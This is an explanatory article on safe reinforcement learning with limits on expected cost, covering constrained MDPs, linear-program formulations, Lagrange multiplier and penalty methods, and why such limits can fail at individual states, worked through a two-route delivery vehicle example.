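# Safe reinforcement learning with limits on expected cost: how the methods work, what they guarantee, and why the limits can fail at individual states

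## What is a constraint in reinforcement learning, and what makes it implicit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid or limit certain events, such as collisions, overheating or draining a battery. Most methods represent these events with a cost, a number the agent receives at each step along with the reward, and require the expected total cost of a run to stay within a set limit.

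A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step t, the agent observes a state s_t, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ. A policy π, often a neural network, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories.

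To score a policy, researchers add up the rewards along each trajectory, count later rewards for less, and average over trajectories:

J_R(π) = E[ R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … ]

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The score J_R(π) is the expected discounted return.

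### The constrained problem

If a designer discourages accidents by subtracting points from the reward, someone has to decide how many points an accident is worth. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that it is often more convenient to specify constraints separately from the reward. In their example, an industrial robot arm experiments as it learns to assemble a new product, and could damage itself or the plant or hurt people working nearby.

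The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It is an MDP with an added cost function C, which assigns a number to each step just as the reward function does, and a budget d. Writing J_C(π) for the expected discounted total of the costs, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own function and budget, and a feasible policy has to meet all the budgets. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that J_C has the same structure as J_R. This is a practical advantage, because the methods that estimate and improve returns work on costs almost unchanged.

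Most of what follows can be illustrated with a delivery vehicle that chooses between two routes once per trip. Route A gives reward 1 and cost 0. Route B gives reward 2 and cost 10. The expected cost must stay within a budget of 2.5, so always taking A is feasible, while always taking B has a cost of four times the budget. If the vehicle takes B with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p and its expected cost is 10p. The constraint 10p ≤ 2.5 gives p ≤ 0.25. Since the expected reward rises with p, the best policy takes B with probability 0.25 and has an expected reward of 1.25.

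Neither fixed choice does as well as randomizing. Any ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that takes the same action every time it visits a given state, so the policy here needs to randomize only because of the constraint.

### Visit frequencies and the linear program

With more than one state, the problem looks much harder to solve directly. The probability of being in a given state at step t depends on all the choices before it, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the expected cost over the first t steps is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, with a degree that grows with t. A change of variables removes the difficulty. Instead of asking what the policy does in each state, one asks how often it ends up doing it:

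x(s,a) = the sum over t of γ^t × Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The discounted visit frequency of the pair (s,a) is x(s,a), and the values for all pairs make up the policy's occupancy measure. If γ = 0.9 and a policy is certain to take action a in state s at steps 0 and 2 and at no other step, then x(s,a) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

Return and cost are both plain weighted sums of visit frequencies. Each pair contributes its frequency times its reward, or its frequency times its cost. Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, of course, because an agent can only leave states that it has reached. The condition is a bookkeeping equation for each state, which says that total visits to s equal the starts in s plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The whole problem becomes

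maximise Σ x(s,a) R(s,a)

subject to

- Σ x(s,a) C(s,a) ≤ d,
- Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′),
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The objective and constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear program, which long-established solvers handle reliably. The budget adds one constraint. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy: π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_a x(s,a). Eitan Altman proved in 1999 that the two formulations are equivalent for finite problems. He also proved that any occupancy measure achieved by a policy that remembers the past can be achieved by a memoryless one, so it is enough to consider policies of the form π(a|s). Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate these theorems.

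Many texts multiply x by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add up to 1, and the budget then needs the same factor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) scales only the frequencies in its program. With γ = 0.99, code written that way would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

The linear program also explains why the policy may need to toss a coin. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, and the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* explain that a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints. Without a budget, there is one constraint per state, which leaves room for one action per state, so the policy is deterministic. Each budget adds a constraint and so allows one more positive entry. Altman's general result is that with K budgets, there is an optimal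 policy with at most K extra actions in total across all states, so with one budget the policy needs to toss a coin in at most one state.

In the two-route example, the frequencies are x_A and x_B, with x_A + x_B = 1 and 10x_B ≤ 2.5. The feasible region is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). The reward, x_A + 2x_B, increases along the segment towards (0.75, 0.25), so that point is the optimum. The example shows that a single constraint is enough to make randomising optimal, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomising with problems that have several constraints.

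Where the randomness occurs matters very little mathematically. By another of Altman's theorems, the occupancy measure of any policy is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A fleet in which every vehicle draws lots on every trip therefore has the same expected cost as a fleet in which one vehicle in four always takes B. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies that limit the number of random draws along any trajectory, with the limit set by the number of constraints, whereas a memoryless random policy may have to keep drawing forever.

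Zadorojniy and Shwartz also note that the best policy generally depends on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP. Suppose that only half of all trips reach the junction between A and B, and the other half end early at no cost. The expected cost is now 0.5 × 10p, so the vehicle may take B half the time when it reaches the junction. This is twice the risk it was allowed to take there before, although the road is just as dangerous.

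### Costs from samples and constraints from formulas

Setting up the linear program requires knowing P, R and C for every state and action, which is rarely possible for the systems people want to control. A robot whose state has ten coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, has ten billion states, and its transition probabilities are usually unknown.

A learning agent instead estimates J_C(π) by running its policy and averaging the costs it records. The policy that chooses B with probability 0.25 meets the budget exactly, but its average cost over a batch of 100 trips will typically miss 2.5 by about 0.4, and it will exceed the budget in roughly 45 batches out of 100. The estimate is less reliable when costs are rare. If each trip on route B had a one-in-ten chance of costing 100 and otherwise cost nothing, the average would still be 10, but an agent that had tried B five times would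 have a 59 per cent chance of never having seen any cost.

A constraint of this sort is implicit because the agent knows it only through sampled costs or a model fitted to them. A constraint can be implicit even when the cost function is known. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an example from process control, a grid of operating conditions in which the temperature must not exceed a maximum. It is easy to check a temperature against the maximum, but the agent has to learn how often its policy will lead to the hot region, which depends on the dynamics of the plant.

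An explicit constraint is a known formula in the state and action, which anyone can evaluate before the action happens. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*, write such constraints as

f(a; s) = 0 and g(a; s) ≤ 0,

and they require both to hold in every state. Their motivating cases are a robot that has to keep to a particular surface and a power system that has to generate what its customers demand. For a system with two generators and a demand of 100 megawatts, f could be a_1 + a_2 − 100, and if the first generator can deliver at most 60 megawatts, g is a_1 − 60. A policy that proposes 70 and 30 meets the equality and breaks the inequality by 10. Arithmetic is enough to find this out, and no generator has to run.

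Explicit constraints can be easy to enforce when the list of actions is finite. In *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent builds a graph step by step and can take only actions that pass every constraint check. This gives an ordinary MDP with a different set of actions in each state. The paper calls it a CMDP, although no expected cost appears in it, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a method limits. Continuous actions are harder to constrain because they can't be listed and checked one by one.

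The word "implicit" has no standard meaning for constraints in reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues apply it to all earlier safe reinforcement learning, whose constraints they describe as only "implicit inequality ones". Two years earlier, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) used "explicit" and "implicit" more narrowly, for constraints that must hold at each single step. It calls a limit on storage capacity explicit because a closed formula exists, and a limit on network latency implicit because nobody can write down exactly how latency depends on the action. Its distinction does not cover limits on expected total cost. The wider sense is more useful here because, with both a limit on expected cost and a learned limit at each step, the agent has to estimate whether it is complying.

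### Soft, probabilistic and hard

Ding and colleagues classify earlier methods by whether the constraint is soft or hard, whether it applies to a cumulative total or to each instant, and whether the method can handle equalities as well as inequalities. The largest group is soft, cumulative and limited to inequalities. It includes *Constrained Policy Optimization* and its successors, as well as methods based on penalties or on Lyapunov functions, a tool from stability theory. Their table lists methods with Lagrange multipliers, which give cost an adjustable weight, as both cumulative and instantaneous. A smaller group of soft methods applies the constraint at each instant, for example by correcting the policy's action with a learned safety layer. The hard methods are all instantaneous and can also handle equalities, but those that came before Ding and colleagues' own method each work only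 for constraints of a specific form, and some only for one application, such as robot manipulation or power grids.

The sorting is useful, but it conflates how strictly a constraint must hold with what the agent knows about it. Ding and colleagues treat "implicit" and "soft" as near-synonyms and say that hard constraints take explicit form. But a constraint can be both hard and implicit. A car must never hit a pedestrian, yet no formula in the car's state and action predicts exactly what the pedestrian will do next. A constraint can also be explicit and soft, as when a designer writes it as a formula but merely penalises violations.

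Their table also has no entry for a hard cumulative constraint, such as the one on a drone that has to return on one battery charge. The drone must keep its total consumption within the limit on every flight, however low its average consumption is. Wachi and colleagues include this kind of constraint, in which total cost stays within its threshold with probability 1, among seven common formulations. The list begins with the ordinary limit on expected total cost and ends with limits that hold with probability 1 at every step and can change over time, as speed limits do along a road.

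Control engineers use a different scale. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest, the system satisfies c ≤ 0 at all times, where c is a function that turns positive when something is wrong. In the middle, it satisfies c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability p, and setting p = 1 gives back the highest level. The lowest level only encourages compliance, either through a penalty on violations or through a limit on the expected total, E[Σc] ≤ d. The CMDP therefore belongs at the bottom. The two routes show how much the levels differ in what they permit, if one applies each of them to the cost of a whole trip:

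| Requirement | Largest share of trips on B | Expected reward | Level of Brunke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 2.5 | 25% | 1.25 | soft |
| Cost above 2.5 on at most 1% of trips | 1% | 1.01 | probabilistic |
| Cost at most 2.5 on every trip | 0% | 1.00 | hard |

The middle level is weaker than it may sound when p applies to each step separately, as it does in their definition. If a system complies with probability 0.99 at every step and violations are independent, about 63 per cent of hundred-step runs will contain at least one violation.

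Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, adopts the three levels and classifies CMDP methods as soft because they encourage the policy to respect the constraint but guarantee nothing. That is an accurate description of individual trips but a less accurate one of the constraint itself. J_C(π) ≤ d is strict, and a policy with an expected cost of 2.6 is infeasible. The constraint is soft only in the sense that it limits the average cost, so the cost of a single trip can still exceed d.

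Bouvier also classes as "soft" some methods that aim to satisfy a limit at every step, because they have no proof that they succeed. His levels rank methods by what they can guarantee, whereas Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from what the problem requires. An ordinary CMDP limits the expected total cost. A state-wise CMDP requires C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w for every transition on every trajectory that the policy can produce. One of their examples is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, however careful it has been before. They ask separately whether a method complies throughout training or only once learning has finished, since a policy that ends up safe may have violated the constraint many times during training.

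Zhao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both call their formulations special cases of the CMDP, although their requirements are much stricter than a budget on an average. A budget on expected cost can enforce such requirements if the cost is 1 at each violation and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected total cost is then the expected number of violations per run. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed that number, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the different formulations. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees that a run has at most a 1% chance of containing a violation, and a budget of zero guarantees that violations have probability zero. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies for humanoid and flying robots, covers both cumulative and probabilistic constraints within one general class of limits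 on trajectories.

However, an agent that learns from samples cannot guarantee zero violations by setting a zero budget. A zero budget rules out violations only if the true expected cost is zero, and the agent can only estimate that cost. After a hundred runs without a violation, the estimate is exactly zero, but at 95 per cent confidence the policy could still fail on almost 3 per cent of its runs.

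## How do multiplier and penalty methods trade reward against cost?

An agent that learns from samples cannot set up the linear program, so it needs another way to keep its expected cost within the budget. The most common approach is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximize this adjusted reward, and the remaining difficulty is finding the right λ.

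The formal version is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, or price. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one with the highest expected total of r − λc. That is an MDP with a modified reward.

Setting the multiplier λ by hand works badly, because a value that is too high for one task can be too low for another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested several fixed values on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25 per cent on average torque. At λ = 0.1, a running robot called HalfCheetah averaged 13.9 per cent torque but earned a reward of −0.4, compared with almost 3,000 when there was no penalty on torque. With the same λ, a humanoid averaged 28.5 per cent and broke the limit.

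Multiplier methods therefore adjust the price during training. They alternate between two updates:

1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The price goes up when the policy exceeds the budget and down when it has budget to spare.

### When the right price exists

A feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least P*, the highest reward of any feasible policy. Each nonnegative multiplier thus gives an upper bound on P*, and the dual problem is to find the multiplier with the lowest bound. If the lowest bound equals P*, the duality gap is zero and strong duality holds.

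For the delivery vehicle that takes route B with probability p,

L = 1 + p − λ(10p − 2.5) = 1 + 2.5λ + p(1 − 10λ).

Below λ = 0.1 the last term is positive, so always taking B is best and the bound is 2 − 7.5λ. Above 0.1, always taking A is best and the bound is 1 + 2.5λ. The two lines cross at λ = 0.1, where the bound is 1.25. This equals the reward of the best feasible policy, so the gap is zero. The value 0.1 is also the reward gained per extra unit of budget, because one more unit lets the vehicle take B on an extra tenth of its trips, which raises the reward by 0.1.

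*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that strong duality holds for CMDPs, even with continuous states and actions, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible. Strict feasibility, known as Slater's condition, means that the policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The policy that always takes A meets this condition, with 2.5 units to spare.

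The proof relies on return and cost being linear in the occupancy measure. Take the best policy for a budget of 1 and the best policy for a budget of 3. The average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return for a budget of 2 is therefore at least the average of the other two. This makes the best return a concave function of the budget, so a straight line can touch its graph from above at the budget d, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier.

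Strict feasibility keeps the price finite. If a policy π† leaves s units of the budget unused, then P* is at least J_R(π†) + λ*s at the right price λ*, and so

λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π†)) / s.

If π† always takes A, the bound is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, which happens to equal the optimal multiplier. The bound grows as s shrinks. With a budget of zero and costs that are never negative, no policy can have an expected cost below the budget, so the theorem does not apply.

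The proof also assumes a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval and the policy is evaluated on the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the interval is a single point.

### What changes with neural networks

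Paternain and colleagues extend their result to policies with finitely many parameters, such as the weights of a network. They assume that the network can imitate any policy to within ε, so that in every state the action probabilities differ by at most ε in total. Solving the dual problem then gives a value that falls short of P* by at most

(B_0 + ΛB) × ε / (1 − γ),

where B_0 is the largest possible reward per step, B is the largest cost per step and Λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. With B_0 = 2, B = 10, Λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 3, when the total discounted reward can be as high as 200.

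The networks in common use don't satisfy the assumption. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most of them output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. The best policy for a constrained problem may need to split its choices, for example by turning left a quarter of the time and right the rest, but a bell curve over steering angles can't represent that split.

The convergence theorem for the alternating updates also assumes that, for every value of λ, the learning algorithm gets within some δ of the best policy. Nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. The theorem also concerns the value of the Lagrangian, which can be nearly optimal even when the policy is poor. At λ = 0.0999, for example, the maximum of the vehicle's Lagrangian is 1.25075, very close to the correct value, but the policy that attains it takes B on every trip and incurs four times the permitted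 cost.

In their experiment, an agent on a small grid can reach its goal by a safe bridge or a shorter unsafe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier value, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one gradient step per multiplier value, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap grew when the policy had to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

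### Why the policy keeps switching

Suppose the vehicle finds the best route for the current multiplier at every update, and the multiplier's step size is 0.01. Taking B raises the multiplier by 0.01 × (10 − 2.5) = 0.075, and taking A lowers it by 0.025. Starting from a multiplier of 0.085, the updates go as follows.

| Price λ | Best route | Reward | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | B | 2 | 10 | 0.160 |
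| 0.160 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0.135 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 0.110 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.085 |

After four updates the multiplier is back where it started. Over the cycle, the average cost is 2.5 and the average reward is 1.25, the same as for the best policy, but the updates never produce that policy. Instead, every fourth policy has an expected cost of 10, and the other three have an expected cost of zero. A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but the vehicle still switches completely between A and B.

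Knowing the correct multiplier, λ = 0.1, would not determine p, because the two routes tie at that value and every p maximises the Lagrangian. The correct multiplier doesn't depend on the budget here. With a budget of 5, the vehicle should take B half the time, and the correct multiplier is still 0.1.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why this problem is widespread. When the multipliers are fixed, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. So if only a random policy solves the constrained problem, it and some deterministic policy must score equally at the right multipliers. In the paper's example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. At the right multipliers, all policies score equally.

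What the updates do guarantee concerns the average. If the price never hits its floor of zero, adding up K updates gives

λ_K − λ_0 = η × the sum of (J_C(π_k) − d) over all K policies.

The average excess over the budget is therefore (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK), which tends to zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded. If the multiplier reaches its floor, the average excess can only be lower. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the long-run average along the agent's actual trajectory meets every limit with probability 1. They assume a strictly feasible policy, bounded signals and unbiased estimates. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is now the largest gap between a signal and its limit. For the vehicle, B is 7.5, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.28 in average reward, although the cycle in the table loses nothing.

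This is awkward for anyone who wants to train a policy and then deploy it, since stopping at an arbitrary update may leave them with the policy that always takes B. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multiplier λ after training, in response to what happens in use. Their policy receives λ as an extra input and learns how to act at each value. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

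Alternatively, an operator can store all the policies and draw one at random before each run, which makes the expected cost equal to the average of their costs. But storing thousands of networks is impractical, and averaging their weights produces a different policy, whose expected cost may not equal that average.

### Counting violations without cancellation

Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which its successive policies fall short of the best one. The matching quantity for a constraint is the sum of J_C(π_k) − d over all the policies used, so a policy whose cost is below the budget offsets one whose cost is above it. The vehicle's total returns to zero after every cycle, which this measure counts as no violation. This is a weak standard of safety, because a collision under one policy still causes harm even if the next policy keeps the vehicle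 parked.

The stricter measure adds up only the excesses, max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), so it grows by 7.5 in every cycle and reaches 7,500 after 4,000 updates. A bound on this total is far more informative, because if the total after K updates is at most C√K, then at most C√K/ε of the policies can exceed the budget by ε or more. With C = 10 and ε = 1, that allows 1,000 such policies among the first 10,000 (10 per cent) and 10,000 among the first million (1 per cent). Violations of this size become rare, but the bound can't be used to predict when they happen.

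The cycle in the table cannot satisfy a bound of this kind, since its total excess grows in proportion to K. To satisfy one, an algorithm has to make the policies themselves settle down. A small bonus for randomness can do this. Suppose the vehicle also earns τ times the entropy of its choice, a quantity that is largest when A and B are equally likely. The best probability of taking B is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 10λ)/τ)),

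which falls smoothly as the price rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.1. With τ = 0.2 and the same step size, the price moves from 0.085 to 0.128, 0.123 and 0.122, where it stays, and p settles at 0.25. Only the first policy exceeds the budget. In larger problems the bonus also shifts the optimum slightly, so an algorithm has to shrink it over time without bringing the cycle back.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one. Its proof evaluates the constraints at an averaged occupancy measure, so the result applies to the average policy. If the vehicle's limit were tightened from 2.5 to 2.4, its average cost would have a margin below the real limit, but the individual policies would still have a cost of either 0 or 10.

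### Multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

With a deep network, finding the best policy for each value of the multiplier λ before changing it would take far too long. Tessler and colleagues' method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), instead updates a critic, the policy and the multiplier together, at different speeds. The critic, a network that predicts the future total of the penalised reward r − λc, learns fastest. The policy changes more slowly, in the direction that raises the critic's prediction. The multiplier changes slowest, so it stays nearly constant while the policy learns.

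RCPO adjusts the multiplier using the measured value of the original constraint, but uses a discounted sum of costs to guide the policy and critic. This lets it handle constraints that a critic can't easily learn, such as a limit on the average torque over a run. Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible. The assumption is plausible for torque, because a robot that applies no torque is within any limit.

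The guarantee covers only the policy reached after infinitely long training. That policy may not be the best feasible one, and any number of violations may occur during training. In the torque experiments, RCPO's HalfCheetah finished at 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit, with a reward of 1,547, and its humanoid finished at 24.3 per cent.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doubt that the policy will reliably settle when several policies tie. They ran a method that updates the policy and multipliers together for 400,000 rounds on their three-region problem, and the policy kept switching. It also responded late to changes in the multipliers. One multiplier passed the point at which the agent should change its behaviour at around round 382,000, but the behaviour changed only at around round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during that delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

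The best-known deep versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, come from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. Each adds a multiplier, λ, to a standard algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of data and takes several gradient steps on it. It clips its objective to remove any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the distance between the old policy and the new one. The Lagrangian versions update the policy to increase an estimate of reward minus λ times cost, then adjust λ according to how far the measured cost is above or below the limit. In the first tests on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, these simple methods did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which surprised the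 researchers.

The bookkeeping argument for the average also applies to these algorithms, because it does not depend on how the policy changes. If the multiplier follows the plain update and stays bounded, the measured cost averaged over training cannot remain above the budget. There is no similar guarantee for the last policy, which is usually the one people deploy.

### Damping the oscillation

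The oscillation does not go away when the policy changes gradually. Suppose that p follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and the price follows the excess cost, both in continuous time:

dp/dt = 1 − 10λ

dλ/dt = α(10p − 2.5)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −100α(p − 0.25),

which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The probability swings around 0.25 forever, and the price follows a quarter of a cycle behind.

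Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle delay when they trained simulated robots. They recognised it from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to overshoot. The usual remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also responds to the current error and to its trend. Their multiplier is

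λ = K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂,

with a floor at zero. Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of excesses and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

In the vehicle's equations, a proportional term of strength β adds −100β × dp/dt to the right-hand side. This acts as friction, so the swings die out and p settles at 0.25. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the budget. If the budget is 25 and the cost has just risen from 20 to 24, the integral term may still be zero. With K_P = K_D = 0.1, the proportional and derivative terms then give a multiplier of −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so training already pushes the policy to slow down.

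Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym environments when they used the ordinary multiplier. With a simulated four-legged robot, proportional control damped the swings at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Strengthening the integral term alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and reward fell. To compare settings, the researchers added up the cost above the budget during training, without letting updates below the budget offset it. By this measure, proportional control helped over a wide range of step sizes.

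They also addressed the sensitivity of all multipliers to reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct multiplier is 10 times larger and the controller's existing settings are all wrong. They scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

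No theorem covers each policy the PID method produces during training, and the friction argument assumes that the policy changes gradually. If every update found the best policy for the current multiplier, the vehicle would still jump between A and B whatever the controller did. The benefit also varies in practice. *Saute RL* (2022) finds no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

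### Barriers and exact penalties

Penalty methods add a fixed function of the cost to the objective instead of learning a multiplier. The shape of that function determines how the method behaves near the budget.

Interior-point policy optimization, introduced in *IPO* (2019), uses a logarithmic barrier. It adds log(d − J_C)/t to PPO's objective, where t is a positive constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so the policy stays away from the edge. For the vehicle, the objective is

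1 + p + log(2.5 − 10p)/t,

and its maximum is at p = 0.25 − 1/t. With t = 20 the vehicle takes B on 20 per cent of trips and has an expected cost of 2.0. With t = 50 the figures are 23 per cent and 2.3. The barrier therefore finds a single random policy within the budget, which the multiplier's cycle never does, and it pays for this with a little reward.

Every policy during training is feasible if the first one is, the cost is known exactly and no step jumps across the barrier. If the vehicle starts at p = 0.5, the objective contains the logarithm of −2.5, which is undefined. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is a problem for networks with random initial weights and for noisy cost estimates. Even at p = 0.23, where the policy is safe, roughly a third of batches of 100 trips will have an average cost of 2.5 or more, which makes the barrier undefined.

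*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty that is zero while the expected cost J_C is within the limit d and grows linearly above it. The method, P3O, subtracts κ × max(0, J_C − d) from the objective, so it can start from an unsafe policy. For the vehicle, the objective has slope 1 up to p = 0.25 and slope 1 − 10κ after that. If κ is greater than 0.1, the second slope is negative and the maximum is at p = 0.25. If κ is less than 0.1, the vehicle always takes B. The penalty is exact, meaning that a finite κ gives the same solution as the constraint, as long as κ exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 0.1 here.

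A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, does not have this property. The objective 1 + p − κ(10p − 2.5)² is largest when the excess is 1/(20κ), which is positive however large κ is.

Choosing a very large κ to be safe can leave much of the budget unused, because the cost is an estimate and the penalty applies whenever a batch happens to exceed the budget. Suppose the vehicle estimates its cost from batches of 100 trips, takes small steps and uses κ = 20. A batch above the budget then pushes p down 199 times as hard as a batch within it pushes p up. The two balance only when about one batch in 200 exceeds the budget. This happens at an expected cost of roughly 1.6, which leaves more than a third of the budget unused.

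Zhang and colleagues prove that each penalised update has the same solution as the constrained update it replaces, and they bound the error from using sampled trajectories. Every new policy would therefore stay within the estimated budget if each update reached its solution. A few gradient steps may not reach it, so policies could still violate the limit during training.

Penalty methods also bring back the problem of choosing by hand how heavily to weight cost against reward. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses P3O to train a walking robot, with a separate adjustable weight for each constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which builds on P3O's penalty, deliberately permits unsafe policies during training so that the agent can explore more freely. The user still chooses the penalty coefficient, which follows a linear schedule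 in the experiments.

### Correcting the multiplier's delay

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to combine a learned multiplier with an immediate penalty. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, starts from a geometric question: how far do the policy's parameters θ have to move to get back within the budget? Let g(θ) be the estimated excess and ∇g its gradient, which shows how quickly the excess changes with the parameters. If g were a straight slope, the shortest way back would have length

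g / ‖∇g‖.

Steps need to be shorter where the slope is steeper. A penalty that ignores the slope can overshoot where it is steep and recover slowly where it is gentle.

CSPO builds this distance into the objective by subtracting (α/2) × w × max(0, g)², where w = 1/‖∇g‖² and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the excess to remove. The effect on the policy's gradient is the same as replacing λ with

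λ + α × w × max(0, g).

The second part takes effect as soon as the policy exceeds the budget and stops when the policy is back within it, while the learned multiplier can adjust at a separate rate.

Suppose the vehicle always takes B and the multiplier is 0.085. The ordinary method continues to favour B until the multiplier passes 0.1. With p as the only parameter, the slope of the cost is 10, so w = 0.01. With the correction and α = 0.85, the effective multiplier is 0.085 + 0.85 × 0.01 × 7.5 = 0.149, so the policy starts moving towards A at once. The correction shortens the delay, but it can't replace the learned multiplier. If the learned multiplier were still zero, the effective multiplier would be only 0.064, and the vehicle would stay on B.

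The theory has the same limitation. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the excess if the excess is above a threshold. This threshold is lower for larger α and higher when the reward gradient is steep. Below it, the reward term can still outweigh the correction, so the excess may not fall. They also prove that CSPO has the same solutions as the original problem, where a solution is a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, because the extra term is zero for every feasible policy. An idealised version of the updates approaches a point that nearly satisfies those conditions. None of these results guarantees that every policy during training stays within the budget.

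Their experiments cover nine simulated tasks, with training runs of 500 epochs and a budget of 25. Besides final reward and cost, they report three measures of recovery:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the budget, not counting the first 30 per cent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the budget.
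- Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

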